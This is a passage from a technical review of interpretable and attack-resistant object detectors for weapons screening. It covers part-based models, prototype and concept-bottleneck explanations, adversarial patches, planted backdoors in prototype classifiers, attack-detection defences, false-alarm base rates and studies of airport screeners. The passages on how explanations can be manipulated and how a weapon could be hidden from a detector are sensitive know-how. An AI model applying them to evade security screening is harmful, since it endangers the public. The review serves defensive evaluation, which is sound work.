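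ROCK's developers removed its components one at a time and attacked each version. The table shows accuracy on photographs of ten classes, including cars, birds and people.

| Model | Clean images (%) | Attack, 1/255 (%) | Attack, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone as an ordinary classifier | 80.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Labels pixels by whole object | 82.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Labels pixels by part | 84.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
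| Parts and links, equal weights | 81.1 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| Full ROCK | 80.7 | 28.2 | 8.6 |

Under the weaker attack, ROCK scored 22.8 points higher than the ordinary classifier. Labelling pixels without using parts accounted for nine of those points. Part labels added five more and the link rules added eight, but the rules also lowered clean accuracy by almost four points.

These budgets are small compared with the 8/255 allowed in many of the studies described earlier. At 2/255, ROCK was right less than 9% of the time. When Li and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, it beat an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by about 1 to 7 percentage points at 8/255. In one of the better cases, on a dataset with 125 classes, ROCK scored 17.3% and ResNet-50 scored 11.5%.

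ROCK's robustness is also hard to measure. Attacks usually follow the gradient of a model's output, but a yes-or-no rule about whether two parts touch has no gradient. An attack may therefore fail because its search is weak rather than because the model is robust. To address this, Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks and reported the lowest accuracy across them. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, still warns that ROCK's robustness may be overestimated.

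ROCK's part maps were less robust than its labels. In the published examples, it still named the object correctly after an attack, but its part segmentation was badly disturbed. An operator who saw the garbled map could recognise the attack, or could dismiss a genuine alarm.

### What remains of the gain on a larger collection

Early part-based models used small datasets because few photographs had labelled parts. PartImageNet++ provides part labels for 100 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on these labels, used it to label parts in the rest of ImageNet, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict parts as a side task.

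This classifier, MPM, was only slightly more robust than the same network with adversarial training alone. Under an attack of 4/255, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 67.1% to 67.8%. A two-stage model that classified from the parts reached 38.7% under attack and needed more than twice as many parameters.

MPM discards its part predictions after training, so the operator has nothing to check. Its small gain comes from better features and does not depend on reasoning the operator can see. *Feature Averaging* (2024) likewise reports, from theory and experiments, that finer-grained labels made classification more robust.

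Part labels also did little to make the model's errors resemble people's. On a measure of this similarity, an ordinary network scored 0.195 and one trained with part labels scored 0.204. Adversarial training alone raised the score to 0.252, and adding part labels raised it to 0.261. If robustness and interpretability both depend on using the features people use, adversarial training contributed far more here than part labels did.

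Li and colleagues also report that MPM's backbone improved both the clean accuracy and the robustness of an object detector. This is the most direct evidence that part labels can help detection, although the operator would still see ordinary boxes.

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling parts in 91,000 new images, or roughly five minutes per image. At that rate, 10,000 X-ray images of weapons would take almost 900 hours, and overlapping objects might make them slower to label than photographs. When the researchers trained the network on parts using only the hand-labelled images, without the automatic labels for the rest, accuracy under attack fell to 33.0%, below that of the network without parts.

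Some objects have no useful parts. For a flatworm, the annotators treated the whole animal as one part. A block of explosive has no useful parts either, so a part-based detector can do little to explain why it flagged one, although this is the kind of detection screeners most need explained.

### A patented detector that checks its first guess

A US patent, *Process to make machine object detection robust to adversarial attacks* (2024), describes a system that looks for parts one at a time instead of segmenting the whole image. A neural network first guesses what the object is. The system then selects a region that should support the guess, identifies the part there and estimates the probability that someone has tampered with it. It revises the guess and repeats these steps with another region until one answer is certain enough.

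Suppose a sticker on a car makes the first guess 70% ostrich and 30% car. The system then finds a wheel. If a wheel would turn up in that region with a probability of 0.6 for a car and 0.01 for an ostrich, the probability of a car becomes

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.96.

The calculation also accounts for how parts occur together. Once the system has detected a car's boot, it should rate tail lights as more likely than headlights.

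The system estimates the probability of tampering using small networks, each trained to reproduce normal examples of one type of part. In the patent's example, the part classifier identifies an altered S on a stop sign as a 4. The network for 4s reproduces the altered S badly, which suggests that the identification is wrong.

An operator could not interpret these parts directly, because the system finds them by grouping similar pieces of training images and gives each group a number instead of a name. This avoids the work of labelling, but somebody would have to work out what "part 17" means before it could be useful as a reason. In the patent's claims, the final label controls an autonomous machine such as a vehicle, with no provision for an operator.

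The evidence is also much narrower than the title. The inventors tested only two elements of the system, the automatic parts and the networks that reproduce them, by classifying pictures as stop signs or other traffic signs. They report higher accuracy under attack than an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, particularly against strong attacks. The attack was digital, although in the patent they also promise protection against stickers. They did not report testing the step-by-step checking or the detection of objects in a larger scene.

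### Class prototypes in PIEDet

*PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) changes the part of YOLOv8 that assigns labels. The detector works on three grids, a fine one for small objects and two coarser ones for larger objects. On each grid, it stores one prototype per class and one for the background, so a detector for twelve classes has 39 prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers that the detector learned in training, not a picture of a particular object.

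At every grid position, PIEDet compares the image features *z* with the prototype *p* of each class:

response = σ(*z* · *p* + *b*)

Each class has its own constant *b*, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *z* = (2, 1), the handgun prototype is (0.8, 0.6) and *b* = −1. The sum is 1.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, which gives a response of 0.77. For a phone prototype of (0.6, −0.8) with the same constant, the sum is −0.6 and the response is 0.35.

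An ordinary one-stage detector usually scores a class in nearly the same way as PIEDet, by multiplying the features by learned weights and adding a constant. PIEDet differs mostly in its training. One penalty keeps the prototypes of different classes at roughly right angles, so that features resembling one do not also activate another. A second penalty encourages prototypes to respond only inside the labelled boxes of their class.

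The operator sees one heat map for each class, made by averaging the responses from the three grids. Two people carrying pistols would appear on the same map, which shows where handgun-like features are but not which features support which box. Because it is an average, the map also differs from the response that produced any single detection. As with other heat maps, rescaling the colours can make weak evidence look strong.

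PIEDet was more accurate than YOLOv8 and ran slightly faster. AP50 averaged over the classes rose from 64.4% to 69.1% on photographs taken in low light, from 74.4% to 76.0% in real haze, and from 62.3% to 66.3% on ordinary photographs. The components had to be used together, though. In low light, adding only the reward for responding inside the boxes lowered the score to 58.6%.

PIEDet's maps come from its own classification step, which might make them more faithful than post-hoc maps. Xiang and colleagues compared them with ODAM and D-RISE on insertion, where higher scores are better, and deletion, where lower scores are better.

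| Images | Insertion, PIEDet / ODAM | Deletion, PIEDet / ODAM | Hottest point on the object, PIEDet / D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 40% / 46% |
| Real haze | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 16% / 37% |
| Artificial haze | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 69% / 75% |

ODAM did better on deletion in all three collections, and PIEDet did slightly better on insertion in two. The clear advantage of the built-in maps was speed, since D-RISE took about 20 times as long on the images with real haze. The shared map may partly explain the low scores for the hottest point, because its peak can fall on only one of several cars.

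Xiang and colleagues call PIEDet robust, but they mean robust to darkness and haze. Nobody in the study tried to fool it.

### ProtoP-OD's coloured maps

*ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) inserts a layer of 300 prototypes between the backbone and the transformer of a version of DETR. Each prototype is assigned to a class in advance. At each position in the image, the layer compares the features with all the prototypes and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The transformer receives only the information in these shares.

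An operator can view the result as a coloured map. In one photograph of children, blue marks bodies, green marks heads, purple marks ties and orange marks the space between people. A second map shows only the positions the detector used for a particular box, coloured by prototype. A plain heat map would show those positions but not which prototype the detector matched at each one.

The colours leave out part of the information. Suppose the "torso" prototype has a share of 0.4 at one position and the other 299 account for the remaining 0.6. The map shows only the torso colour, but the transformer can use all 300 shares. To close this gap, the researchers trained versions that use fewer prototypes at each position. The table gives mean average precision on COCO over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%.

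| Version | Active prototypes per position | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No prototype layer | None | 40.0% |
| Standard ProtoP-OD | 300 | 38.0% |
| Sparse | About 8 | 36.7% |
| Winner only | 1 | 33.3% |

The standard version of the map lowers detection performance by two points, and a version that shows everything passed on to the transformer lowers it by 6.7. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues argue that the explanations justify the loss, but they did not test whether the maps help anyone judge a detection.

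The prototypes have no names, so users have to learn what each one responds to by looking at examples, and several may respond to much the same thing. The stages before and after the prototype layer also stay opaque. An operator can see that the detector found a "head" pattern, but not why it did or how the transformer turned the pattern into a bounding box.

ProtoP-OD also has difficulty with rare classes that often appear beside common ones, because it may represent the rare object with the common object's prototypes. This could matter for weapons, since a handgun in somebody's hand is a rare object beside a common one. The maps might help an engineer notice the problem in testing, if a missed gun appeared in the colours for "person".

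The reported experiments do not include an adversarial attack, but they show why a prototype layer does not by itself protect a detector. The layer uses features computed by the backbone, so an attacker who can change those features can give the prototypes false evidence.

### Prototypes that match the wrong thing

ProtoPNet, a bird classifier, compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the similarities. Its explanation is, in effect, that this head looks like that head. This can mislead users because ProtoPNet compares lists of features, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that images with similar features need not look similar to people.

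In the first experiment, pixel changes of at most 8/255 made a prototype of a bird's head match the stomach, even more strongly than it had matched the head in the clean image. The species label stayed correct. This is the same kind of manipulation as an attack on a saliency map, but here the explanation is part of the model's own computation.

The researchers tried the manipulation on 200 correctly classified images. They counted an attempt as successful if they could move the match of any of the five most similar prototypes. They repeated the test after adversarial training.

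| Backbone and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Successful manipulations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

With ordinary training, the prototypes did not protect the label or the explanation. Adversarial training, which is meant to protect labels, made the explanations much harder to manipulate but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. About a third of the images were still vulnerable with one backbone and about a quarter with the other.

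The second experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of half the bird species with heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice, and ProtoPNet learned to use these traces. With ResNet-18, its accuracy was 80.2% on test images compressed the same way and 44.8% on the uncompressed originals. The explanations showed matching patches of birds and gave no sign that compression mattered.

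A security company could make this mistake by collecting its gun images from one source and its harmless images from another. The detector might then learn to tell the two cameras apart, while its prototypes showed convincing pictures of gun barrels. In the bird experiment, compressing randomly chosen training images largely solved the problem. Accuracy rose to 76.3% on the original images and was 74.7% on compressed ones. But someone would have to suspect compression before trying this fix, and the explanations would not have given them a reason to.

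Developers can also penalize unstable prototypes during training. PIP-Net, a later prototype classifier, trains on two randomly altered copies of each image, with a higher penalty when corresponding patches activate different prototypes. If a patch gives two prototypes shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both copies, the penalty is −ln(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.20. If the shares swap in the second copy, the penalty rises to 1.71. This trains the model to ignore ordinary alterations, but an attacker searches for the most damaging alteration, which random copies are unlikely to include.

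### Manipulated prototypes

Someone with access to the model can corrupt its explanations more thoroughly. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) replaced the stored bird parts in ProtoViT, a prototype classifier, with parts of cars. The altered model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, but it explained its decisions by the birds' similarity to pictures of cars.

This explanation is obviously absurd, but a subtler substitution would be harder to notice, especially if the operator saw only small patches. For example, a model that justified its pistol alarms with patches from pictures of drills might seem reasonable, since both objects have a handle and a trigger. Baniecki and Biecek warn of visual confirmation bias, in which people accept a match because it looks like what they expected to see.

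They also planted backdoors in a PIP-Net model that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. A trigger in the image changed the prediction from benign to malignant. The explanation revealed a simple backdoor because one of the prototypes highlighted the trigger. In a disguised version, the model showed its original explanation beside the new prediction. In a third version, it showed a different explanation that drew attention away from the trigger. PIP-Net's penalty for unstable prototypes did not prevent any of these attacks.

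Both attacks require someone to alter the finished model or interfere with its training. A buyer can therefore trust the model's own explanations only as far as they trust the people who built and delivered it.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck replaces stored examples with named concepts. One network estimates whether each concept is present, and a second, usually simple, step computes the label from those estimates alone. An invented gun classifier might use this rule:

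score = 2 × barrel + 3 × trigger guard − 4 × battery pack − 2

With estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.4 − 2 = 1.8. If any positive score raises an alarm, this object does. A screener who sees that the "trigger guard" is the handle of a hairdryer can set that concept to zero, which lowers the score to −0.6 and clears the alarm. A heat map does not allow this correction because it has no quantities that the screener can change.

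The same simplicity can help an attacker, who can see from the weights that the trigger guard counts for more than the barrel in raising an alarm. Lowering the trigger guard estimate alone from 0.8 to 0.1 would reduce the score to −0.3 and hide the gun. In this example the label depends on several readable concepts, but falsifying one is enough to change it, as with the strict rule for parts.

An ordinary neural network produces the concept estimates. An estimate of 0.8 for "trigger guard" does not show which pixels produced it, and the network may have learned to infer the guard from the barrel or the background. The operator can check whether a trigger guard is visible but cannot tell whether the network used it.

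Baniecki and Biecek discuss concept bottlenecks as a defence against the attacks they carried out on prototypes. A concept layer has no stored image patches for an attacker to replace with cars, but it is still vulnerable to small changes in the input. Baniecki and Biecek cite researchers who examined how such changes affect concept bottlenecks and proposed adversarial training as a defence.

Concept bottlenecks originally needed people to label every concept in the training images. Later versions generate a list of concepts automatically, which has let developers apply them to datasets as large as ImageNet. But the examples chosen to define the concepts can strongly affect the explanations, so two suppliers could give different reasons for the same alarm.

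Whether an operator can correct a concept also depends on the workflow. If screeners review only the images that raise an alarm, they can cancel a false alarm by setting a mistakenly detected "trigger guard" to zero. They cannot restore a "trigger guard" that an attacker has suppressed to prevent an alarm, because they never see that image.

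## Defences that show the operator an attack

No defence described so far stops every attack, so developers can add a second component that checks for signs of an attack and gives the operator a reason to suspect one. DetectorGuard does part of this by raising an alert when it finds an object that the detector has not boxed.

Such alerts could make a large difference in alarm-only review. In the earlier invented example, a hiding attack cut the chance of an alarm to 20%, and operators who confirmed 90% of alarms stopped only 18% of threats. If a second component flagged 90% of the attacked images that raised no alarm, 92% of threats would reach the operator (20% + 90% × 80%). At the same confirmation rate, the operator would stop 83% of all threats. This assumes that the component detects hiding attacks, which some of the designs below cannot do.

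### Comparing a label with its explanation

An attack that changes a classifier's label may leave its saliency map almost unchanged. Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, used this as a test:

1. A classifier labels the image.
2. An attention network makes a mask of the pixels that mattered most to the classifier.
3. A second classifier, trained only on such masks, guesses the label from the mask.
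4. If the two labels differ, the system treats the image as attacked.

If an attack turns a ship into a "frog", for example, the mask may still look like that of a ship.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the test caught between 86% and 96% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack. It also flagged about 39% of clean images, mainly because the second classifier recognised only 60% of the masks. The test made no mistakes on images whose masks the second classifier recognised correctly, but nobody could select only those images in practice, because that requires knowing the right label in advance.

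The researchers did not try an adaptive attack. An attacker who changed the mask to match the false label would pass the test. Later work on manipulated explanations showed that attackers can alter both the label and the explanation.

### X-Detect's second opinion

Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) designed *X-Detect* for shopping trolleys with cameras, where a thief might put a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the detector labels it a carton of milk. X-Detect takes the camera image and the detector's label for the main object, and runs two tests to check the label without relying on the detector's own explanation.

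One test cuts the object out of its background and compares it with ten stored photographs of each product. It counts matching key points, which are small distinctive details such as the corner of a printed letter. It then chooses the most common label among the seven photographs with the most matches.

The other test makes altered copies of the image by blurring, sharpening, darkening, adding noise and slightly changing its style. It runs the original detector on every version and picks the label with the highest total probability. A patch optimised for the unaltered image may lose its effect on the altered copies.

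X-Detect raises an alert when it labels a product differently from the detector. The operator sees either lines joining matching details in the product and a stored photograph, or the altered images with the label each produced. Both displays show the evidence that triggered the alert, so the operator can check, for example, whether the lines connect two wine labels. Neither display explains why the detector made its mistake.

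For the physical test, Hofman and colleagues put 17 patches on real products and recorded 1,700 videos with patches and 1,700 without. They counted only the attacks that had fooled the detector. The table separates the Faster R-CNN detector for which they made the patches from three detectors of other designs. The combined vote adds the probabilities from both tests, while the two-tier version raises an alert only if both tests disagree with the detector.

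| Version of X-Detect | Attacks caught, Faster R-CNN | False alarms, Faster R-CNN | Attacks caught, other designs | False alarms, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored photographs only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| Altered images only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| Combined vote | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| Two-tier | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |

Hofman and colleagues built their own versions of two earlier defences that learn what patches look like, and these caught only 13% and 40% of the attacks on Faster R-CNN.

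The claim of no false alarms therefore holds only for the two combined versions, and only with some detectors. If the videos were independent, zero false alarms in 1,700 of them would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger because the videos showed a small range of products in one trolley.

Hofman and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that targeted each test separately and both together. The search never produced a working patch under X-Detect's real settings. After they relaxed the settings, the patches fooled the detector in 53% to 99% of attempts, and X-Detect caught at least 90% of the successful ones. They conclude that evading X-Detect is impossible, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The search may have been weak because a count of matching details, like ROCK's rules about touching parts, has no gradient.

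### From the shopping trolley to security

In every attack in this test, the detector still drew a box around the object but gave it the wrong label. A wrong label is enough for a thief who wants to pass off wine as milk, but someone carrying a gun would prefer that the detector draw no box at all. X-Detect could help against an attack that relabels a pistol as a phone, provided the system also checks objects that don't trigger an alarm.

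The stored photographs may work less well for weapons, because a plain metal pistol has few key points, while the print on packaging provides many. In a baggage X-ray, surface details largely disappear and objects overlap. The trolley's cameras also film one main object at close range, unlike a camera watching a crowd.

Hofman and colleagues point out that the shop also benefits from repetition, because a thief will probably try to steal several items and each one gives X-Detect another chance to catch the attack. If X-Detect misses 12% of attacks and the misses are independent, it will miss all three of a thief's attempts only 0.2% of the time. An attacker who brings one gun through one entrance gives a detector only one chance.

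Adding a product requires stored photographs but no retraining, so a security team could add a newly discovered type of weapon the same day. Hofman and colleagues leave security applications to future work.

### LogicDef's rules about the scene

An object's parts and surroundings can also reveal a false label. *LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) gives the example of a train that is labelled "cat" because of an adversarial patch. The object has a door and a window and stands on tracks, none of which fits a cat.

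LogicDef defends an image classifier that labels objects whose boxes are already known. It also needs a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them, such as "has" and "on". From the scene graphs of training images, it learns rules like this one:

X is an aeroplane if X has Y, and Y is an engine (confidence 0.94)

It can add rules from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday knowledge. To label an object, LogicDef multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by

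exp(20 × the summed confidence of the rules that support the class).

Suppose a patch makes the classifier assign a probability of 99% to "cat" and only 0.1% to "train". One satisfied rule for "train" with a confidence of 0.9 multiplies the 0.1% by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, which puts "train" far ahead of "cat". The rules therefore nearly always override the classifier. To limit the errors this could cause, LogicDef considers only the 15 classes whose training images most resemble the attacked object in the classifier's features. A strong enough patch might remove the true class from that list.

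When the labels differ, the operator can read the rule that applied and look for the door or the tracks in the image. This is the clearest explanation of any design in this section, and the operator can follow it without knowing anything about neural networks.

Choosing among 150 classes, the classifier correctly identified 36.1% of objects in clean images. With patches covering up to a fifth of each object, LogicDef identified 34.9%, compared with 15.2% for an adversarially trained classifier. LogicDef's figure fell to 31.6% when the relations came from software, as they would in a real system, instead of from human labels. The main results do not include a false-alarm rate, but a classifier that is wrong about most objects will often conflict with the rules even when nobody has attacked it.

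Yang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They excluded attacks on object detectors and assumed that the attacker targets one object's label and does not alter the scene graph. The CAA attack described earlier violates this assumption by relabelling neighbouring objects to support the false label. An attacker who hides an object also leaves LogicDef with no label to check.

LogicDef was more accurate on trees and buildings under attack than the undefended classifier was on clean images, so the surroundings evidently help a lot to identify these objects. They help much less with a concealed weapon, which can lie among any clothes in any suitcase. The approach is more promising for vehicles, since the label "boat" is plainly wrong for an object with wheels on a road. *NeuroShield* (2026) applies similar reasoning to traffic signs, whose shapes and colours follow fixed rules.

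### AdvPatchXAI's learned parts

AdvPatchXAI detects adversarial patches rather than objects. In *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector*, Kumar and Agarwal (2025) trained it to classify whole images as clean or patched. It could therefore flag a patch that hides an object from a detector, although they did not test it as part of a detection system.

Like PIP-Net, the prototype classifier described earlier, AdvPatchXAI compares regions of the image with parts it has learned from training images. Kumar and Agarwal added a penalty for redundant features to make the parts differ more. A final layer with few nonzero weights adds up the matches and classifies the image as "clean" or "patched". The operator sees the regions that contributed to the classification beside the learned parts they resemble. This can direct attention to a suspicious area, but it doesn't show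 what the patch conceals.

The *Supplementary Material* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2025) shows how much the result depends on the training patch. The researchers trained each version on one kind of patch and tested it on nine others. With a ResNet-50 backbone, average accuracy on COCO images was 99.3% after training on the best patch and 79.7% after training on the worst. When they also added natural noise to the images, average accuracy ranged from 96.1% to 69.1%. With noise, a smaller network, MobileNet, reached 89.6% at best and 50.2% at worst. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) also covers patches and noise.

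The supplement reports adaptive attacks on the ResNet-50 version of AdvPatchXAI trained on the best patch. Attackers with full access reduced its accuracy to between 91.3% and 93.8% on the seven patches listed. These are good results, but for a favourable version. The supplement does not report whether the altered images still fooled the model that AdvPatchXAI was meant to protect, which a real attacker would also need.

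### When two tasks disagree

A security system could also run two models that perform different tasks on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, combined an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they overlap by at least half and have the same label. The consistency score is equivalent to

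2 × matches / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model),

and a score below a chosen threshold raises an alert.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving photographs, with whole-image perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The best pairs reached 99.9%, and every pair exceeded 85%. However, the AUC does not give the detection rate or the number of false alarms at the threshold a system would use.

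The best pairs had similar backbones. An attack on one model transferred to the other but caused different mistakes, so their outputs conflicted strongly. In one such pair, attacking the detector cut its mean average precision from 30.2% to 0.2% and the segmentation model's from 19.8% to 1.5%. The operator would be reliably warned of the attack but couldn't rely on either model's labels.

These attacks disturbed objects throughout the image. An attack on a single object could be much harder to notice. If both models find the same five objects, the score is 1. If an attacker then hides one pistol from the detector but not from the other model, the score falls to 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.89, which is close to the 0.91 that one of the tested pairs averaged on clean images. A system could instead raise an alert for every unmatched object, but ordinary disagreements between the models would also trigger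 alerts.

In the adaptive attack, Chen and colleagues tried to fool both models and make their mistakes agree. The average score was 0.52, up from 0.10 under an ordinary attack on the detector, and the AUC fell to 95%. They acknowledge that the attack could be improved. The attack compared the models' candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression, whereas the defence compares the final results.

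They also drove a car towards a printed stop sign that fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres. The segmentation model still found the sign, and the system detected the conflict. It only logged the alert, so the test did not show how a driver or operator would respond.

The adaptive attacks on X-Detect, AdvPatchXAI and the task-disagreement method all came from those defences' own developers. In a broader and less encouraging comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences, though complex or randomised defences resisted them relatively well. It also found that a defence's accuracy at detecting patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the attacked object.

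### How false alerts swamp real ones

A more basic problem with attack alerts is that attacks are rare. Suppose a security system checks a million images, ten of which contain an attack, and the defence catches nine of the ten. These numbers are invented, but the first three false-alarm rates in the table are close to the rate in the 2017 test, the rate for X-Detect's combined vote on other detectors, and the upper limit for X-Detect's perfect result.

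| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Genuine alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 390,000 | 9 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 9 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 9 | 1 in 223 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |

For half the alerts to be genuine, the defence could raise only nine false alerts per million clean images. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alert rate was no higher, a vendor would have to run it on about 333,000 independent clean images without a false alert. The 1,700 videos used for X-Detect are far too few for that. Catching all ten attacks instead of nine would hardly change the table.

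A defence whose alerts are mostly false may still be acceptable if each alert takes seconds to check. Dismissing 2,000 false alerts at ten seconds each would take under six hours. Opening 2,000 bags would take far longer, and operators may stop taking such alerts seriously. An attacker could also cause more false alerts by handing out shirts with harmless printed patterns that trigger the defence.

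Jing, Wang and colleagues argue in *False Positives Matter* (2026) that developers of patch defences have neglected false positives. Their method, SATED, reasons about what a suspicious region shows before treating it as a patch, and explains its decision. They report that it significantly reduces false positives, but a security buyer would still have to measure the rate on images from its own cameras or scanners.

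### When the object is still unidentified

An attack alert means only that the detector's output may be wrong. The object may not be a weapon, since a patch could cover a pistol, a phone or nothing of interest. None of these studies tested what an operator should do next, but the workflows described earlier suggest a procedure.

The operator should first set aside the detector's label, even a harmless one, and inspect the original image without boxes or heat maps. If a pistol is in plain view, the operator should treat the case as an ordinary weapon alarm. If the object is clearly harmless, the operator can dismiss the threat but should still report a suspected attack on the detector.

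If the operator still cannot identify the object, they should seek a view that the attack is unlikely to have affected. A screener can send the bag to secondary screening, and a camera operator can check another angle or ask a guard to look from a safe distance. Any alert the operator sends should describe an unidentified object and possible tampering, not a confirmed gun. The alert's status, including any cancellation, must also be clear to everyone who receives it, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School showed.

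Software may offer the operator a repaired image. *Saliuitl* (Victorica et al., 2025) locates suspected patches, fills them in and runs the model again. It reports recovering up to 43 percentage points more correct results in object detection than recent defences, at the same rate of lost predictions. The operator can use the repaired image as a clue to what the patch covers, but the filled-in pixels are a guess. If the software mistakes part of a gun for a patch, it may erase the evidence, so the operator should not clear an object just because the model finds no threat in the repaired image.

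The response also depends on how the attack reached the detector. If the attack is a printed patch, staff can watch the person or bag carrying it. A perturbation across the whole image suggests that someone has access to the camera feed or the scanner's network. Every image from that source is then suspect, including those without alerts, so the operator should switch to another source or to manual checks until technicians have examined the suspect one.

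## What operators do with alarms and explanations

The case for interpretable detectors rests on the assumption that operators make better decisions when they see the detector's reasons. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on airport screeners, students and online volunteers. The baggage experiments below used simulated detector errors, not attacks. These experiments show how people cope with a detector that fails, but an attacker might choose errors that are harder to notice.

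### Alarms that point to the wrong place

In full review, a screener has to look beyond the area that the detector marks. In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated explosives detector frames something harmless in a bag that also holds a gun or a knife. They call such an alarm a miscue. The results come from 99 professional airport screeners, after the researchers excluded people with very low detection rates or incomplete trials. The paper gives the original number of screeners as 115 in its highlights and 112 in its method section.

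Each screener inspected 534 images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. The images included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. For every screener, the detector framed 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. Only the location of the wrong alarms differed:

- One group saw all 32 on bags without a prohibited article.
- Another saw all 32 as miscues, half on bags with a gun and half on bags with a knife.
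- A mixed group saw 16 on harmless bags, eight on bags with a gun and eight on bags with a knife.

Both groups that saw miscues missed more knives than the group that saw only ordinary false alarms, by about eight percentage points. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise. All three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs.

Huegli and colleagues had warned the screeners about miscues and given them 66 practice images with feedback. The screeners recognised most of the wrong alarms, so they were not simply believing the detector. They may instead have stopped searching too early once they had dealt with the frame.

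A single miscue may lower detection by more than eight points. Only half the knife images in the miscue group had a miscue, so if the other half were unaffected, detection fell by about 16 points on the images with one. But the mixed group saw half as many miscues and detected knives about as poorly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign of another item in the bag, which the mixed group could not do.

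An attacker who made a detector report a false object might distract a screener in the same way. A heat map could help the screener reject the false object, but it would not reveal a knife elsewhere in the bag.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to secondary screening, while screeners continue to search the images for guns, knives and bombs. A bag with a miscue would then get extra attention. However, the second screener would have to open the bag, because a test for explosive traces does not find knives.

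### True alarms that screeners ignore

Screeners also dismiss correct alarms. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for airport-security research, summarises an experiment with three simulated explosives detectors. The first resembled equipment in use at the time, the second raised fewer false alarms, and the third imitated a checkpoint that switches the detector on for only a quarter of bags. A screener was counted as following an alarm if they judged that the bag contained a threat.

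| Simulated detector | Explosives flagged | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true, but they did not always follow the right ones. With the first detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires, battery and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. The screener and detector together therefore found fewer bare explosives than the detector had flagged by itself. The earlier *a* × *h* calculation assumed that operators confirm 90% of true alarms, which would be far too optimistic here.

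Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms start to ignore alarms in general. But the screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false alarms. They also found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, even with the detector that flagged only 21% of explosives.

The proportion of true alarms would be much lower at a checkpoint. CASRA estimates that simulated explosives, including those in covert tests, appear in 1% to 2% of X-ray images. In 1,000 images with ten explosives, the first detector would raise about nine true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be true. With twenty explosives, 8% would be true. The experiment does not show how often screeners would follow such unreliable alarms, but the trend is not encouraging.

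CASRA recommends that screeners send every flagged bag to secondary screening when fewer than half the alarms are true. It considers this feasible without extra staff if the detector flags about 5% of bags. The advice conflicts with the premise that an operator needs reasons in order to overrule a detector. When the threat was a bare explosive, screeners in this experiment overruled the detector too often. Forbidding this could prevent more misses than providing an explanation, which they might also disbelieve.

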